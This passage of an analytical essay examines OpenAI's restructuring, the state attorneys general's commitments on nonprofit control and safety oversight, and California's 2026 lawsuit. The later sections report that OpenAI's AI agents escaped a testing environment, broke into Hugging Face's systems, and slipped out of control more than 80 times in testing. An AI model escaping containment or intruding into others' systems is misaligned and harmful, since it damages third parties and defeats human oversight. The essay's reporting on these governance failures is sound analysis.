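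OpenAI argued that even if a charitable trust existed, no one had diverted its property. It said the charity's assets were mainly its financial stakes in the business, and that the nonprofit had received a capped stake in 2019 as fair payment for what it transferred, based on an independent valuation. OpenAI's lawyers distinguished three of the petitioners' cases, which involved fraudulent telemarketing or the transfer of a charity's assets to its members. They didn't discuss *Queen of Angels*, the case closest to the December plan. They also left control out of their description of the charity's assets, though OpenAI's opponents considered it the charity's most valuable asset.

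There was also a dispute about which state's law applied. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs. The petitioners accepted this for matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but argued that California law governs the trust over OpenAI's assets because the nonprofit built them up while based there. They cited a 2012 California decision that makes an exception when another state has a closer connection to the dispute.

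OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point while the company was cooperating with both offices. This was sensible, since they could still raise it if Bonta sued. So in the negotiations, Bonta relied on authority that no court had tested in this case. Winning the argument might not have helped OpenAI much, because it would still have had to deal with Jennings and *Oberly*.

### New York and the Trump Foundation

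New York, for example, acted against the Donald J. Trump Foundation when the IRS had taken no public action. The state attorney general's office first ordered the foundation to stop soliciting donations in New York because it hadn't registered properly, according to Just Security's *Object Lessons in Mismanagement at the Donald J. Trump Foundation*. In June 2018 Barbara Underwood, then the attorney general, sued the foundation, Trump and three of his children.

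Underwood's investigators found that the Trump Foundation's board hadn't met since 1999. The foundation had spent $100,000 to settle a legal claim against Trump's Mar-a-Lago resort and $10,000 on a painting of Trump, and his campaign staff had decided which charities got money from a $2.8 million fundraiser. The foundation paid federal penalty taxes on three improper transactions only after the state began investigating, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General Underwood Announces Lawsuit Against Donald J. Trump Foundation* (2018). It still hadn't paid them on the two largest transactions. Underwood referred the case to the IRS, but POGO, a watchdog group, noted that the agency didn't have to follow up.

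Five days after the suit, Owens told CNN's Cillizza (2018) by email that he thought the foundation might be unique in the variety and scope of its violations. He said that none of the 882 private foundations in an IRS study released in 1990 had behaved even remotely as badly. He added that the same facts could lead to federal penalties as severe as a tax equal to all of the foundation's assets. Owens predicted that a New York court would impose penalties and remove the directors, but would delay dissolving the foundation until any federal charges were resolved.

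He was wrong about the delay. Trump's foundation agreed in December 2018 to dissolve, and later arranged to divide its remaining $1.78 million among eight charities. In November 2019 Justice Saliann Scarpulla ordered Trump to pay the same charities another $2 million, according to FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Donald Trump*. The attorney general had asked for $2.82 million plus a penalty of twice the damages. Scarpulla awarded less because the money from the fundraiser had ultimately reached veterans' charities. She refused the penalty because Trump had accepted conditions on any future role in a New York charity, including that most of its directors be independent of him. Trump also made 19 admissions, according to Axios' *Trump pays charities $2M to resolve foundation funds misuse lawsuit* (2019).

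The case supports Owens's view that a state can step in when the IRS doesn't, but New York was slow too. The misconduct Underwood alleged went back more than a decade, and the case took 17 months from the suit to the decision on damages. Scarpulla also dismissed the claim for an injunction while the case was pending, the remedy an attorney general would most want against a deal about to close. The facts were also unusually easy, because it doesn't take a valuation expert to show that a charity shouldn't buy a portrait of its president to hang at his golf resort.

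### Limits on the states

Underwood's office named six lawyers handling the case, which involved a foundation with less than $2 million left to distribute. Partners at two major law firms, Jenner & Block and Wachtell Lipton, wrote OpenAI's reply to the petition. Philip Hackney's complaint that the states, like the IRS, are failing at charity oversight is easier to understand given these numbers, because a state can put together a strong team for one famous case but not for every charity.

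Politics also constrains the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because voters elect them. The Trump Foundation dismissed New York's suit as politically motivated. In California, Bonta faced pressure from respected people on both sides. The head of the California Endowment, a large health foundation, signed the petition against OpenAI. Her predecessor, Robert Ross, joined a commission advising OpenAI on its charitable work. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI listed Ross and its California grants.

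Bonta and Jennings had a stronger case for keeping the nonprofit in control than for demanding any particular price. A price approved by a board free of conflicts is hard to challenge in court because, as Jones wrote, a fair process will typically make the price count as fair. But Hedley and the other signatories argued that under Delaware law even disinterested directors can't bind a charity to a deal that clearly threatens its purpose or its assets. Giving up control of the company that builds AGI is arguably such a threat, while a debatable price rarely is.

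## What Delaware and California did about OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, negotiated with OpenAI rather than suing to stop its restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments. Most of these protect the nonprofit's control over safety, and few concern the price the nonprofit received. OpenAI has kept most of the commitments that outsiders can check, but there is much less evidence that the nonprofit supervises the company in practice.

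### The review

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned to restructure, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She asked to review any deal before it closed, and her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse it. Bonta's inquiry may have started earlier, in about April 2024, because he described an investigation of a year and a half in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

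On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Both attorneys general had pressed for this, but OpenAI may have had another motive. Elon Musk's group had bid for the nonprofit's assets in February. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering new powers for the nonprofit's board as a defence against a takeover, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Those powers included choosing the company's directors, which the states later secured for the nonprofit. So Jennings and Bonta may have won something that OpenAI's leaders partly wanted anyway.

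The attorneys general also used the review to press OpenAI about its products. In September 2025 they met its lawyers and wrote to the company about harm to children who used ChatGPT, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. They told OpenAI that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", according to Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. Unlike most companies, OpenAI had to take that argument seriously, because it needed both officials to let its deal through.

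OpenAI gave formal notice of the final deal on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed its agreement on 27 October, and Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, when the deal closed. If the states had waited for formal notice to start work, they would have had less than three weeks.

### How the commitments work

The most important commitment, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. Suppose OpenAI has a new model ready, but its staff find that it could help amateurs attack hospital computers. Fixing the problem would take two months and cost $1 billion in lost sales. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the lost sales, which the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh against the danger.

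On everything else, such as prices or lobbying, they can take shareholders' interests into account. A lot therefore depends on what counts as a safety decision, which the memorandum does not fully define. It refers to the work of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The board set out the committee's powers in a September 2024 document, which OpenAI had not published two years later.

That committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if the model passes the company's risk thresholds. A contract with the PBC gives it a right of approval over safety matters. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and see the same papers as its directors. The PBC must also give the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two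 disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides, so on paper the PBC can't withhold help from the committee without that board's consent.

The nonprofit also appoints all the PBC's directors through a special class of shares, called Class N, and can remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the nonprofit holds 26% of the common stock and votes against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares:

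66.7% ÷ 74% = 90%

This protection will weaken if OpenAI issues new shares to other investors. With a 15% stake, the nonprofit would lose such a vote if holders of 78% of the other shares voted against it.

The overlap between the two boards is the bigger weakness. When the deal closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The states required annual training on the directors' separate duties to each body and, within a year, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Those two directors can ask awkward questions, but the others can easily outvote them.

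Finally, the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of its Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. That is short, but the notice period doesn't start until the state has all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Senior executives must also be available to meet his office every quarter. These terms don't give Bonta a veto, and the memorandum even leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up its Class N shares, though that would presumably count as a change of control and so require notice.

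Both states reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. The agreements made some kinds of enforcement simpler, because proving that OpenAI missed a deadline or withheld a notice would be much easier than proving that its directors neglected humanity's interests.

### The December plan and the final deal

Not For Private Gain compared the final deal with the December 2024 plan and with the structure that OpenAI had used since 2019.

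| | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | None | Appoints directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | Not required | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, reportedly | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
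| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety and appointment powers |
| Promise to help a rival that nears AGI first | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

The promise in the last row comes from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles. In it, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and would start assisting it. The states made the PBC adopt the Charter, but the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

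Part of the increase in the value of the nonprofit's stake came from OpenAI's rising valuation. The reported $30 billion was 19% of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in October 2024, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation it was seeking by January 2025. A stake of $130 billion at 26% implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion by the time of the deal. At that valuation, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion even if the attorneys general had done nothing. But the nonprofit did end up with a larger share, and it kept some control.

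In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim on all profits above the investors' caps. The warrant partly replaces that claim by giving the nonprofit more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From a starting valuation of $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make the company worth around $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit's equity was worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

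Whether that was a fair exchange depends on a guess about the chance of enormous profits, the same guess that made the old claim so hard to price. If the chance was 1%, the warrant alone was a poor substitute for the claim, but if it was 0.1%, the nonprofit did well.

Bonta didn't publicly settle the question. He agreed not to object, relying on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit and on information from OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, objected that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. They also warned investors that a court could still order OpenAI to hand over more shares. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations. Their objection may be too strong,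 since Jennings had advice from Moelis, but her announcement did not state the value of what the nonprofit gave up.

The warrant also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. The nonprofit gets extra shares only if OpenAI grows very fast, and its committee can halt a release. The rule that committee members consider only the mission should stop them from acting on this incentive, but a violation would be hard to prove.

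OpenAI described the nonprofit as "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". Jennings said she was pleased that safety would have "primacy". She told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if it had to.

Public Citizen objected to the whole approach. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged the attorneys general to reject a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit, arguing that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Public Citizen's president, Weissman, called the final deal "impermissible" because it put the nonprofit below the business. Not For Private Gain also considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission, but thought it substantially better than the December plan.

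I think Not For Private Gain is right about the improvement, because the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their say over the business under the December plan. But if the nonprofit never uses its control, Public Citizen will have been right that it was only a formality.

### How the commitments have held

The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its control comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was before a federal court in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported Kolter's testimony that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. That is encouraging, but the committee would also have met little resistance if it had asked only for minor delays. It isn't clear why the committee wanted the delays, or whether it made both formal requests after the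 restructuring.

Musk's suit did not undo the restructuring. A verdict on his claims also could not settle whether the public got a fair deal, because he wasn't suing on the public's behalf. Bonta had refused to let him sue in the state's name, and when Musk named Bonta in the federal case, Bonta asked to be dismissed from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). California's memorandum also preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation. An attorney general could therefore still question the price of the nonprofit's old claim and the directors' loyalty to its purpose.

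Other evidence about the nonprofit's supervision of the company is less encouraging. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, and the nonprofit had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, and it makes sense for the company to employ them, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a body that makes the final decision on whether a model is safe to release.

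In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which was of little use because OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded safer tests if it had known of the danger. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

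Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. That rating seems about right, because a serious accident doesn't prove that directors put profit first. The attorneys general would need records of what the directors knew and discussed to prove that.

The overlap between the boards has shrunk slightly. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards in July 2026. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He is unlikely to approve decisions without scrutiny, since he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI,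 was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Christiano is probably the second nonprofit-only director that the states required OpenAI to have by late October 2026, since his statement and Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) both mention only the nonprofit's board. California's wording calls for a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. That reading would rule out Christiano, but Bonta would have little reason to insist on it.

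The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. It had not published one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026. The memorandum sets no exact date, but the natural deadline for the first report was late October, a year after the deal. The memorandum also specifies almost nothing about the contents, so OpenAI could comply with a short report containing only good news. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain when the committee had used its powers and what resources it had.

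OpenAI's nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, most of it before the restructuring, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That $1 billion is less than 1% of its assets, whereas a private foundation would have to pay out about 5%.

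### California's lawsuit

By July 2026 Bonta's office was investigating OpenAI, either again or still. It confirmed an ongoing investigation in reply to a public records request from EyesOnOpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy reported the confirmation the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the investigation probably began over something other than that incident.

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit is based on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on charity law, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta could have brought the same claims against an AI company that had never been a charity. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, as Boone (2026)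 reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026) and of misleading the public about the danger. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also quotes a warning about loss of control from Christiano, one of the Foundation's directors, without naming him.

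OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

Charity law would have been harder to use, because Bonta would probably have had to show that the nonprofit's directors failed in their duties, which depends on what they knew. In a nuisance case he can focus on the danger to the public, and in an unfair competition case on what OpenAI told its customers.

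The complaint also raises doubts about whether OpenAI kept its 2025 commitment to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office. If Bonta is right, he did not learn what he needed to know about OpenAI's safety problems from a year of regular meetings. He could probably sue over this commitment as well, since disputes under the memorandum go to the same court.

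Suing the Foundation is awkward for Bonta, who is also responsible for protecting its assets. Any penalty the Foundation pays will come out of charitable money. If the PBC pays instead, its other shareholders will bear about three-quarters of the cost.
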